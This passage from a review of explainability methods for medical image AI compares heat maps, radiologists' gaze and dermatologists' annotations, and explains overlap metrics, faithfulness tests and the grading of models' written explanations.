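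The usual-location map was the average of the ellipses for the same finding in other patients. It did better than the whole scanpath, even though it used neither the patient's X-ray nor anyone's gaze. But the gaze record for the patient's own X-ray did contain further information. When Lee, Go and colleagues replaced it with records for other patients who had the same finding and the same location words in their reports, the learned method's hit rate fell by 0.282.

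The learned method gives each fixation a weight based on its position, timing, duration and speed and on the words of the dictation. It beat the best hand-built map by a small margin, and the difference was not statistically significant when every patient counted equally. The time window mattered more. The hand-built map's hit rate rose from 0.733 to 0.798 when the window started two seconds before the sentence instead of half a second before. A keyword rule matched sentences to findings, and nobody checked by hand that it had picked the right moment.

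The timing of eye movements can't establish what a radiologist was looking for at a given moment. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, labelled the same gaze recordings under three different assumptions. The first is that radiologists work through a mental checklist, so each finding has its own stretch of the scanpath. The second is that they explore without a fixed plan, so any fixation made before a finding is mentioned might have been part of the search for it. The third is that they scan the whole image for the first few seconds and then concentrate on one finding at a time. Pham and colleagues could not rule out any of these, so they trained and tested their network, which predicts the purpose of each fixation, under all three. A gaze map for one finding therefore depends on what is assumed about how radiologists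 search.

### How closely does radiologists' gaze agree?

As with diagnoses, a model's agreement with the experts should be judged against the experts' agreement with each other. Lee, Jing and colleagues analysed the gaze of five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. The positions along their scanpaths had moderate average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. But when the researchers turned the gaze data into smooth maps, the average similarity between maps was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical.

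Smoothing can account for much of that difference. The similarity measure was the cosine, which for two round blurs of equal width σ, with centres a distance d apart, is

exp(−d² / 4σ²)

Suppose two radiologists look at points separated by a tenth of the image's width. If σ is a twentieth of the image's width, their maps have a similarity of 0.37. If σ is a fifth, the similarity is 0.94, even though the radiologists looked at the same points. The maps in the study had a different width for each finding, so this formula only illustrates the effect.

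The radiologists also spent most of their time on the same part of the image, the centre. When Lee, Jing and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 4 × 4 grid, the radiologists looked longest at the four central squares, which contain much of the lungs and heart. Two maps with most of their brightness in the centre will look alike, even if the radiologists were examining different things there.

### How a heat map is made

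One of the most common methods for making heat maps is Grad-CAM, which *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* applies to chest X-rays. It works on convolutional networks as follows:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This is a stack of coarse grids, often called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a particular learned pattern is present at each position.
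2. Choose a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and calculate how much its score would change if each value in the grids rose slightly. Average these gradients over each grid to get one weight per feature map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up. Set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the finding remains.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the image in colour.

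Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1. At a position where their values are 3 and 1, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the heat map is bright. At a position where the values are 1 and 4, the total is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which is set to zero.

Enlarging the map in the last step makes it look more detailed than it is. In a typical case, the original grid is 14 × 14 and the X-ray is about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 143 pixels wide. A small nodule may fit inside a single cell, in which case the heat map can't show its outline.

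To compare the map with a drawn region, researchers also need to decide which parts of the map count as highlighted. They often do this automatically with Otsu's method, which finds the brightness threshold that best separates the pixels into a bright group and a dark group. The hit rate needs no threshold because it uses only the brightest pixel.

### Measuring the overlap

If A is the expert's region and B is the highlighted region, the two usual measures of overlap are intersection over union (IoU) and Dice:

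IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A ∩ B| is the area the regions share, |A ∪ B| is the area they cover together, and |A| and |B| are their separate areas. Suppose we divide an X-ray into 100 equal cells. The radiologist's region and the model's region each cover 20 cells, and they share 10. Together they cover 30 cells, so IoU is 10/30 = 0.33 and Dice is 20/40 = 0.50. We can calculate either score from the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). A paper that reports Dice will therefore show higher numbers than one that reports IoU for the same partial overlap.

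Random placement scores above zero on both IoU and Dice. If we picked the model's 20 cells at random, an average of 4 would fall in the radiologist's region. That gives an IoU of about 4/36 = 0.11 and a Dice of 0.20. A randomly placed peak would score a hit 20 per cent of the time.

IoU and the hit rate can give opposite results for the same image. In one X-ray from a 2022 benchmark, the highlighted area had an IoU of only 0.078 with the reference region, but its peak was inside the region and counted as a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference region, but the point chosen to represent the finding lay outside that region and counted as a miss. IoU is more informative when the extent of a finding matters, and the hit rate is more informative when a doctor only needs to know where to look.

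Gaze maps have no sharp edge, so a threshold throws information away. One score that avoids this is histogram intersection, or SIM. We scale each map so that its values add up to 1, take the smaller of the two values in each cell, and add these up:

SIM = Σᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Suppose a radiologist spends 60 per cent of the viewing time on the base of the left lung, 30 per cent on the heart and 10 per cent elsewhere. The model's map puts 40, 10 and 50 per cent of its weight on the same areas. SIM adds the smaller share from each area, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. Identical maps score 1, and maps that don't overlap score 0.

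### Heat maps against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, against radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue and medical devices. Two radiologists drew the reference regions. Three others drew their own regions on the same X-rays, and their overlap with the reference served as the human benchmark. As in the leave-one-expert-out comparison, the benchmark radiologists had no part in setting the standard.

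Unlike the model, the benchmark radiologists knew which findings each X-ray contained. To avoid penalising the heat maps for wrong diagnoses, Saporta and colleagues scored them only on findings that the model had detected. All seven heat-map methods still did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but its IoU was 26.6 per cent lower than the human benchmark on average, and its hit rate 29.4 per cent lower. These percentages come from the July 2022 version of the preprint and may differ in the published article.

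Grad-CAM's results varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76.2 per cent below the radiologист benchmark. But its IoU was higher than the radiologists' for collapsed lung tissue and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. For consolidation, it was 56.1 per cent higher. Consolidation often has vague borders, so the benchmark radiologists probably outlined it differently from the reference radiologists, which would have lowered the benchmark. On hit rate, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

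Even experts' outlines don't overlap closely. The highest average IoU between the benchmark and the reference was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. The radiologists agreed more on a finding's location than on its borders, with hit rates above 0.9 for four of the ten findings. A model with an IoU of 0.6 might therefore be close to the human level for one finding and well below it for another.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar dependence on expert agreement in mammograms. They sorted cancers by how closely the two radiologists' boxes matched and compared the boxes with heat maps from two networks. The heat maps matched the boxes best when the radiologists agreed almost perfectly and worst when they agreed poorly. The networks were also more likely to detect the cancers that the radiologists agreed on. However, the paper describes SIM, the score for the heat map comparison, as comparing histograms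 of pixel values. Taken literally, this would ignore where the bright pixels are, so the detection results are easier to interpret than the map scores.

### Scoring a whole model

Heat maps are usually inspected one at a time, which makes it easy to pick a few that look convincing. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, instead average the IoU or the hits over a whole dataset:

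EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

where N is the number of images and Aᵢ is the overlap score for image i. The result is one number for the model, which its developers can report next to accuracy. The human regions in these experiments came from existing image labels. No experts took part, and nobody asked people which areas they had used.

The first test used images of handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. One network was trained on images in which the square's colour indicated the digit, and another on images in which the colours were random. Both were at least 98 per cent accurate on test images where the colour indicated the digit. But the peak of the heat map fell on the digit in 69.9 per cent of images for the network trained with random colours, and in only 4.8 per cent for the other network. That network's peak fell on the square in 93.7 per cent of images. Randomising the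 colours in the test images cut its accuracy to 46.1 per cent, which confirmed that it had been relying on the square.

A similar test used photographs of faces in which smiling people mostly had black hair and people who weren't smiling mostly had blond hair. A network trained on them was 93.6 per cent accurate at detecting smiles in similarly skewed photographs, though its heat map never peaked on the mouth. A network trained on balanced photographs was about as accurate on the same images, but its heat map peaked on the mouth only 26.3 per cent of the time. Cheeks and eyes also change when people smile, so a network whose heat map rarely peaks on the mouth isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

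The choice of region can therefore determine which model scores better. Bang and colleagues trained three smile detectors on the same balanced data, and all reached 92 or 93 per cent accuracy. One peaked on the mouth in 84 per cent of images, another on the nose in 54 per cent, and the third split its peaks between the two. If we had accepted only the mouth as a valid reason, the second detector would have scored almost zero. A classifier that relies on a lesion's colour could score just as badly against a dermatologist who marks only the irregular border, even if other dermatologists consider colour just as important.

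Bang and colleagues then scored 195 networks on everyday photographs. Scores based on IoU and on hits ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902. The choice of heat-map method affected the scores much more. With Vanilla Gradients, which measures how much the output would change with each pixel, the networks' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2. With Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Vanilla Gradients tends to produce blocky maps for transformers, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs.

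Some highly accurate networks had low scores, and some networks with high scores were inaccurate. The score also did not predict which networks would adapt best to a new set of small photographs. One reason may be that a network can focus on the right object but rely on an unreliable feature of it. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples by their red colour. Its heat map would highlight the apple, but the network would fail to recognise a green one.

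### Models trained on gaze

If experts look at the relevant parts of an image, their gaze might help a model learn. Recent systems for chest X-rays use eye tracking for this purpose, and Chanda and colleagues used dermatologists' annotations in a similar way.

In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system called CoGaze on about 240,000 chest X-rays, of which only 1,711 came with gaze recordings. For those, the training linked each part of the radiologist's dictation to the areas the radiologist was looking at. It penalised the difference between the gaze map and the model's own map, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two maps are identical. The trained model can be used without gaze data.

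Adding this step raised the F1 score of the reports the system wrote from 0.507 to 0.522. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that are reported. Training on the disease labels as well raised the score to 0.525. But a version with the disease labels and only 18 gaze recordings scored 0.489, lower than the version without any gaze recordings. Differences of one or two hundredths may therefore have other causes.

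The gaze recordings also came with additional dictated text, which might have helped by itself. Liu, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by changing only the form of the gaze map. When they replaced the smooth maps with masks that treated all viewed areas equally, F1 fell from 0.525 to 0.509, which suggests that the detail in the maps contributed something. A stronger test would train the model on gaze records swapped between patients, as Lee, Go and colleagues did when testing their maps. If swapped records worked as well as the correct ones, the model would have learned only where findings usually are.

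CoGaze's reports are measurably better, but the only evidence that it looks where radiologists look is example images. Lee, Jing and colleagues measured this agreement for GazeX, the other large system. They trained it to write reports and to predict, for each finding, where radiologists would look and in what order. On the 41 X-rays that the five radiologists had read, the intraclass correlation between the predicted and actual positions was between 0.62 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

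Lee, Jing and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement between people. The comparison is rough, because they used an ordinary correlation of whole scanpaths for the radiologists and a different coefficient, calculated on the centres of gaze clusters, for the model. When the model wrote its own findings, they also stretched the two sequences to line them up, which can make them look more similar. On the smoothed maps, GazeX reached 0.89 with each of the two radiologists it resembled most, and those two reached 0.94 with each other.

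On a separate set of REFLACX readings, the gaze positions GazeX predicted correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. The researchers also used a simpler method to train Qwen2-VL, a general image-and-text model, to draw boxes around the same kind of gaze clusters. Its correlations were 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically, so GazeX predicted gaze considerably better.

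If a model was trained to match radiologists' gaze, a good match on new images shows that it learned something general about where radiologists look. The match is no longer independent evidence of how the model makes its diagnoses, because the training rewarded it directly. A close match from a model that had never seen gaze data would suggest that it had learned to use the same evidence as the radiologists.

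The problem is more serious with GazeX because the predicted gaze is an output of the model, like the report. The model could learn that radiologists who report a collapsed lung look at the lung's upper edge, and output that location while basing the finding on something else in the image. Its predicted gaze would then match the radiologists' gaze but mislead anyone who took it as the reason for the diagnosis.

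Researchers can still hide the predicted area and check whether the diagnosis changes, or add a shortcut such as a ruler or marker to the image and check whether the model ignores it. They can also test the model on radiologists whose gaze it wasn't trained on, although Lee, Go and colleagues point out that the released REFLACX files don't identify the readers. Models trained only on gaze can be compared with drawn regions, which are a partly independent standard. A model's effect on radiologists' work would also be informative, but Lee, Jing and colleagues have not yet measured whether GazeX changes reporting time, missed findings or false alarms.

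### Size, threshold and position

Large findings are easier to match than small ones, for both people and models. In the 100-cell example, the two 20-cell regions have an IoU of 0.33, well above the 0.11 expected from random placement. But if both regions covered 50 cells, random placement alone would give an overlap of 25 cells and an IoU of 25/75 = 0.33. If we correct for chance as kappa does, the 20-cell pair scores (0.33 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.25, and a 50-cell pair with the same IoU scores zero.

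The hit rate has the same weakness. The heat maps for all three smile detectors peaked on the skin of the face in more than 99 per cent of images, although the detectors relied on different features. In the chest X-rays, Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was higher for larger findings and lower for long or irregular ones. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was also wider for small and irregular findings, so Grad-CAM must have located them less well than people did. The preprint's abstract adds findings with several separate areas to this list, but the published abstract does not.

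The threshold can change IoU even when the heat map stays the same. Suppose the radiologist's region covers 20 cells. If the threshold keeps the 5 brightest cells of the heat map, all of which lie inside the region, IoU is 0.25. If it keeps the brightest 20, 15 of which lie inside, IoU is 0.6. If it keeps the brightest 60, which cover the region completely, IoU is about 0.33.

| Cells counted as highlighted | Cells shared | IoU | Peak inside the region? |
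|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 20 | 15 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 60 | 20 | 0.33 | Yes |

Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the test scores can make a heat map look much better than it is. Saporta and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second threshold for each finding, chosen on separate images to maximize IoU. The results were similar, so a poor threshold doesn't explain why Grad-CAM did worse than the radiologists. In the scanpath study, Lee, Go and colleagues also chose the threshold and the amount of blur on separate patients. Their learned weights improved the hit rate but barely changed IoU, which was 0.358 compared with 0.355 for the best hand-built map. The ellipses are only rough outlines, which limits how much a better map can raise IoU.

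Position is the hardest of these confounds to notice. The heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal chest X-ray, and photographers tend to centre skin lesions in the picture. A heat map that is always brightest in the centre would score well on such images whatever the model was doing. The usual-location map, which is also fixed, had a hit rate of 0.504. Studies of heat maps should report the score of such a fixed map for each finding, because only the model's lead over it is evidence of how the model handled the particular patient. Wrong-side errors are also worth counting separately, since a fixed map can't show which lung the fluid is around.

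### A poor model or a poor heat map?

A low overlap score may mean that the model used the wrong part of the image, that the heat map failed to show the part the model used, or both. Saporta and colleagues describe the case where the model used the right part but the heat map failed to show it as the nightmare scenario, because developers might reject a sound model. They conclude that the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

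Their results for medical devices illustrate the difficulty. The network detected pacemakers, tubes and similar objects almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.969. But Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases, and its IoU was 0.163. It seems unlikely that the network could detect devices so well without using them, and a thin tube is much narrower than a cell in a 14 × 14 heat map, so the heat map probably causes much of the mismatch. The network might also have used other signs of severe illness, which are common in patients with tubes.

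A high score is also ambiguous. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out that a heat map can correctly outline fluid around the lungs even if the network based its decision on something else. Such a map would get a full overlap score but hide the fault it was meant to reveal. Earlier research they cite found chest X-ray networks relying on the small "L" and "R" markers that label the patient's left and right sides.

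One way to reduce the ambiguity is to build a network whose map follows directly from its calculations. MedicalPatchNet divides each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores every patch separately for each finding, and averages the scores to reach a diagnosis. Each patch's contribution is its share of the average, so estimating it requires no separate method. Shifting the grid and averaging the resulting maps gives a smoother map.

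Wienholt and colleagues compared this network with a conventional one on the X-rays and reference regions from the Saporta benchmark. The two networks diagnosed almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.907 and 0.908. The patch network's map had an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the conventional network. The higher hit rate may come partly from the better map and partly from the different network, because a network that processes one patch at a time can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image.

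The peak still fell outside the radiologists' region in more than half the cases, and an inaccurate heat-map method is a much less likely explanation for this network. Some misses may reflect shortcuts such as the side markers. Others may have harmless causes. An enlarged heart, for example, doesn't fit into a single patch, so the network has to detect it from fragments, and the most informative fragment could lie just outside the outline a radiologist would draw. Telling shortcuts from harmless misses requires looking at what the high-scoring patches contain.

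## Are the model's explanations sound, and would experts accept them?

An explanation, such as a heat map or a written reason, is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what an expert would say. It can misreport what the model did, or it can be accurate and still strike an expert as nonsense. The overlap between a heat map and a radiologist's outline measures plausibility. Most of the evidence on plausibility comes from dermatologists and radiologists. Tests of faithfulness examine only the model, so most involve no experts, and many use everyday photographs.

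### A convincing map can be wrong

Suppose the photograph of one melanoma in the running example includes a ruler, and the model labels the lesion correctly. A heat map could mark either the lesion's irregular pigment or the ruler, and in both cases the model may or may not have relied on the marked region.

| What the model used | What the map marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | Pigment | Yes | Yes |
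| Ruler | Ruler | No | Yes |
| Ruler | Pigment | Yes | No |
| Pigment | Ruler | No | No |

A dermatologist will probably accept a map that marks the pigment, whichever cue the model used. If the model used the ruler and the map marks it, the map reveals the shortcut, but no dermatologist would accept the ruler as a reason. A map could also mark the ruler when the model used the pigment, if the mapping method responds strongly to sharp edges, like the one in *CAMEO*.

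Even a map that marks the right place shows only a location, not which feature the model used there. Chanda and colleagues, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describe a dermatologist who sees that a map marks the lower left of a lesion. The dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that the model used it, supplying a reason that the map doesn't give.

Making explanations more appealing can make them less faithful. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, asked 24 annotators to rate explanations for pictures of things such as dogs and buildings, and trained a network to predict the ratings. They then adjusted a heat-map method to favour maps with high predicted ratings. For one picture of a building, optimising only for the predicted rating raised that rating from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5 but cut a faithfulness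 score from 0.098 to 0.033. In their other example the rating rose and faithfulness hardly changed, and optimising for both the rating and the classifier's own output improved both scores. Two pictures don't establish a general rule, but choosing a map only for its appeal does not ensure that it reflects what the model did.

### Randomise, delete or plant

A heat map should change when the model does. To test this, researchers make heat maps with a trained classifier, replace its learned weights with random numbers, and make the maps again. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned about melanoma, so if the new maps look the same as the old ones, the maps can't show what it had learned. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which some heat-map methods failed this test.

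The test assumes that a random network responds to different parts of the image than a trained one. That may not hold for a dark lesion on pale skin, since almost any network will react to the lesion's edge. Passing is weak evidence in any case, because a map can change completely between the two networks and be wrong for both. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) makes a similar point about such checks, saying that although failing one reveals a problem, passing one is not enough to justify trust.

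Deletion tests change the image instead of the model. Suppose the model gives the melanoma with the ruler a score of 0.83 and the heat map marks the lesion. We replace the marked pixels with random ones and run the model again. The marked area probably mattered if the score drops to 0.40, but if it only drops to 0.80, the map seems to have missed what the model used, and we can hide the ruler next. Chanda and colleagues ran this kind of test on 200 images, with a range of thresholds for what counted as marked, and concluded that the heat maps of their annotation-trained classifier remained faithful.

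When a deletion test covers a lesion with coloured noise, the score may fall only because the image is unlike anything in the training data, and not because the model has lost information. Scrambling an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph gives a fairer comparison. Deletion tests can also miss redundant cues. If either the pigment or the ruler is enough for a high score, hiding one of them changes little, and the test will wrongly suggest that the model does not use it.

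Planting a cue gives researchers a known right answer. With skin lesions, they could proceed like this:

1. Add a small blue dot to every melanoma in the training set and to none of the moles.
2. Train a classifier on these images.
3. Add the dot to new photographs of moles and confirm that their melanoma scores rise. Otherwise the classifier may not have learned to use it.
4. Check whether the explanation marks the dot.

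The digit experiment by Bang and colleagues was a test of this kind, and the heat maps usually peaked on the coloured square. But Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a planted cue. Whether a method reveals the cue probably depends on the type of cue. A heat map can point to a dot, but it can't single out a slight pink tint that covers the whole photograph. Even a method that finds dots may miss the clinical features that a real classifier uses.

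### Do faithfulness scores give consistent results?

Scores for heat maps need testing too. Fresz and colleagues borrowed a method for this from psychological testing, where the right answer is also unknown. They made mosaics of four photographs, for example two of tabby cats and two of sports cars, and used each heat-map method to explain a network's score for "tabby". If the network can tell cats from cars, the evidence for "tabby" should lie on the cats. Precision is the share of the map's positive weight that falls on the cats, and a random map would score about 0.5.

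If precision is a reliable score, it should rank the heat-map methods in much the same order on every mosaic. Fresz and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on the cats and cars and 0.71 on mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, an older network, it stayed below 0.6, so the best method for one network can't be relied on for another.

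The ranking of the methods also depended on the score used, and no method did well on every score. One method had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because it produced hardly any evidence against a class. The methods generally disagreed on which mosaics were hard to explain.

Consistent scores can still be misleading. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map putting all its weight on a single pixel of a cat would get a perfect score but be useless. They used no medical images, but a mosaic of melanomas and moles would probably resemble their hardest case, two similar breeds of mountain dog. Precision was much lower for those breeds, perhaps only because the network couldn't tell them apart.

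### Explanations in clinical terms

Dermatologists describe lesions by features such as irregular blood vessels or a blue-whitish veil, and several of these can occupy the same spot. Concept-based explanations name the feature instead of marking a place. One widely used method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works as follows:

1. Collect images that show a feature, such as the veil, and a set of random images.
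2. Find the direction in the network's representation that best separates the two sets.
3. For each test image, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the melanoma score.
4. Report the share of images for which it would.

A TCAV score of 0.9 for the veil means that a step towards "veil" would raise the melanoma score of 90 per cent of the images. But if lesions with a veil also tend to have irregular vessels, the "veil" direction will partly represent vessels, and the classifier may be using the vessels.

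Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV with a clinical version of the planted cue. They trained control classifiers to detect a single feature, so they knew which feature a correct explanation should identify. They compared TCAV with their own audit, which uses generated images to increase one feature at a time and measures how the classifier's score changes.

The first control for the veil was faulty. Very few lesions have a veil, so the "high" and "low" training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil labels, but by 1.22 in their vessel labels. The audit found that the control responded mainly to vessels and pigmentation. This may well have been true, but it counted as a failure under the rule the researchers had set in advance. TCAV named the veil and passed, but its example images were chosen using the same faulty labels.

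For the next controls, the researchers paired each image that had a feature with one that lacked it but had similar labels for the other six features. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 controls, while TCAV did so in 11. TCAV did worse partly because, in the layers the researchers used in two of the network designs, the calculation in step 3 gives the same answer for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

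They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which contained nothing useful to learn. The rule for recognising a control would have accepted four of them as pigmentation detectors. Comparing the size of each response with those of the shuffled-label classifiers worked better than checking which feature came first. No dermatologist judged the generated images, and the feature labels came from networks trained on dermatologists' annotations, so the reliability of the controls depends on the accuracy of those labels.

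### A classifier trained to give dermatologists' reasons

Chanda and colleagues built the explanations into the classifier. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and moles. For each image, they chose features from a fixed list and marked where each one appeared. The list included thick branching lines, grey patterns and blood vessels of several shapes as signs of melanoma, and a single pattern in a single colour as a sign of a mole.

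The classifier learned to detect these features instead of the diagnosis, and a simple rule did the rest: two or more signs of melanoma meant melanoma. Training minimised a combined penalty,

L = L_C + 10 L_A

where L_C measures errors in the features and L_A is one minus the average Dice overlap between the classifier's heat maps and the dermatologists' regions. The classifier therefore had to name the right features and produce heat maps in the right places.

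The researchers then compared the classifier's reasons with those of the 116 clinicians in their reader study, who had diagnosed the images without help. They again used Dice to measure overlap, this time between lists of features. If a clinician picks three features and the classifier picks two, with one in common, the Dice score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

| Comparison of reasons | Average overlap |
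|---|---|
| Clinician and classifier, both chose melanoma | 0.46 |
| Clinician and classifier, both chose mole | 0.23 |
| Clinician and classifier, all images | 0.27 |
| Two clinicians, all images | 0.28 |

By this measure the classifier agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that is a low standard, because a typical pair of clinicians shared almost none of their reasons (the median overlap was close to zero). The figures for all images also mix agreement about reasons with agreement about the diagnosis. Nearly every feature on the list belongs to only one diagnosis, so a clinician and a classifier that disagree about the diagnosis can share few features. The published averages imply an overlap below 0.1 on images where they disagree. A fairer comparison would use only pairs of clinicians who had made the same diagnosis.

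The model's regions had an overlap of 0.48 with those of clinicians, compared with 0.39 for a conventional classifier trained on diagnoses alone. The study did not compare these figures with the overlap between clinicians, so it is hard to say how close 0.48 is to the human level.

Clinicians trusted the classifier somewhat more when its reasons resembled their own. When the clinician and the classifier had both diagnosed melanoma, trust and the overlap in their reasons had a rank correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in ranked trust. For moles, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.1. Chanda and colleagues suspect this was because of a feature called "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most moles and the classifier learned to do the same, but many clinicians disagreed.

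Clinicians could judge only whether the reasons were plausible, so their trust is not evidence that the reasons were faithful. The classifier derives its diagnosis from the listed features by a fixed rule, so the list is a faithful account of that last step. But the list doesn't explain how the classifier detects each feature. The annotators knew the diagnosis when they chose the features, and a network could learn to recognise melanomas by any cue, including a ruler in the image, and then report the features that usually go with melanoma.

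The heat maps have the same weakness as those of models trained on gaze. Training directly rewarded the match, so a high overlap is not independent evidence of what the model uses. A better test would be to remove the grey area from the image and check whether "grey patterns" disappears from the list.

A classifier restricted to familiar features may also miss useful patterns that people don't see. Chanda and colleagues think this drawback is acceptable in melanoma diagnosis because clinicians can check the classifier's reasons against the lesion.

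### Scoring written explanations claim by claim

Large language models that accept images can explain an answer in free text, and no fixed list of features limits what they write. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, developed a way to score such text against experts' criteria. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and specialists corrected it. Scoring an explanation then takes four steps, all carried out by another language model, GPT-5-mini:

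1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact.
2. Discard claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. About 77 per cent survive.
3. Group the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and rate each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. Give each claim the best rating of any group it belongs to, give discarded claims 0, and average over all the claims.

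Suppose a model justifies the label "melanoma" with four claims: the lesion has an irregular border, has several colours, contains something bluish, and lies in the centre of the photograph. If the first two claims each fully match a criterion, the third partially matches one, and the fourth matches none, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

Four of the seven tasks in *T-FIX* involve inspecting an image or a signal. They cover maps of how matter in the universe bends light, the changing brightness of objects such as supernovae, photographs from gallbladder surgery, and heart recordings that may show a risk of cardiac arrest. The table gives average scores on 100 examples of each task, without special prompting.

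| Task | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Brightness over time | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Heart recordings | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

All three models scored lower on the heart recordings than on either astronomical task. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not generally help. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

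To check the scoring, doctoral students from the research team reviewed 35 explanations. They rated the matching of claims to criteria 92 per cent accurate, but their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was only 0.41. Kappa may be low partly because they approved most matches, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims each and mostly agreed with the ratings. In the surgical task, they were pleased that statements about screen position earned no credit, because "the lower right of the image" doesn't explain why a surgeon should avoid cutting there. They also found claims about tissue that wasn't in the photograph.

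The score averages over the claims a model makes and ignores those it leaves out, so a single textbook statement can earn full marks. This matters for auditing because a model that relied on a ruler in the image but cited only irregular borders would score very well.

Havaldar and colleagues found little relation between these scores and accuracy, and infer that accurate models do not appear to use expert reasoning. The evidence is too weak for that inference because the scores measure only what a model writes. A model could use the same features as an expert but describe them vaguely, or state the right criteria after reaching its answer in some other way.

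### Specialists as graders

Specialists can also grade the explanations directly. In *CheXthought* (2026), three radiologists graded reasoning about chest X-rays on four scales from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written it. Human-written reasoning averaged 4.81, GPT 5.2 averaged 4.14, MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.89. The graders agreed fairly well, with chance-corrected coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The models scored well below the humans but around 4 out of 5, so a radiologist would find much of their reasoning acceptable.

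Some evaluations are much smaller. For *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one breast radiologist graded 20 cases without knowing the pathology results. The radiologist judged whether the model had interpreted each feature correctly, combined the features logically and justified its final category under BI-RADS, the standard reporting system for breast images. Separate grades are more informative than one overall mark, but one radiologist's grades can't show whether others would agree.

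An overall grade can also hide where the reasoning went wrong. *Med-StepBench* (2026), a test built on CT and PET scans, includes cases in which a model reached a believable diagnosis through incorrect intermediate steps. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) sorts mistakes into misread images, missing medical knowledge and bad reasoning. When the final answer was wrong, knowledge and reasoning errors were more prominent, alongside misread images. A developer would fix each kind differently, since better medical knowledge won't help a model that misreads the scan.

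None of these grades measures faithfulness. The simplest deletion test for a written explanation is to remove the whole image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If a model would have given the same answer without the X-ray, its description of the X-ray is very unlikely to be the reason for that answer, even if a radiologist would grade the description highly.

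### Changing the image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to change the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers using pairs of these images, one scored as benign and the other as malignant.

They trained ten image generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Each generator had to keep the lesion recognisable, make the picture look real and move the classifier's score to the requested side of its threshold. An earlier version of the method could also alter features that made no difference to the classifier, so they added a constraint to prevent this. They compared the two generated versions of each photograph with each other, rather than with the original, because any general change made by the generator would appear in both.

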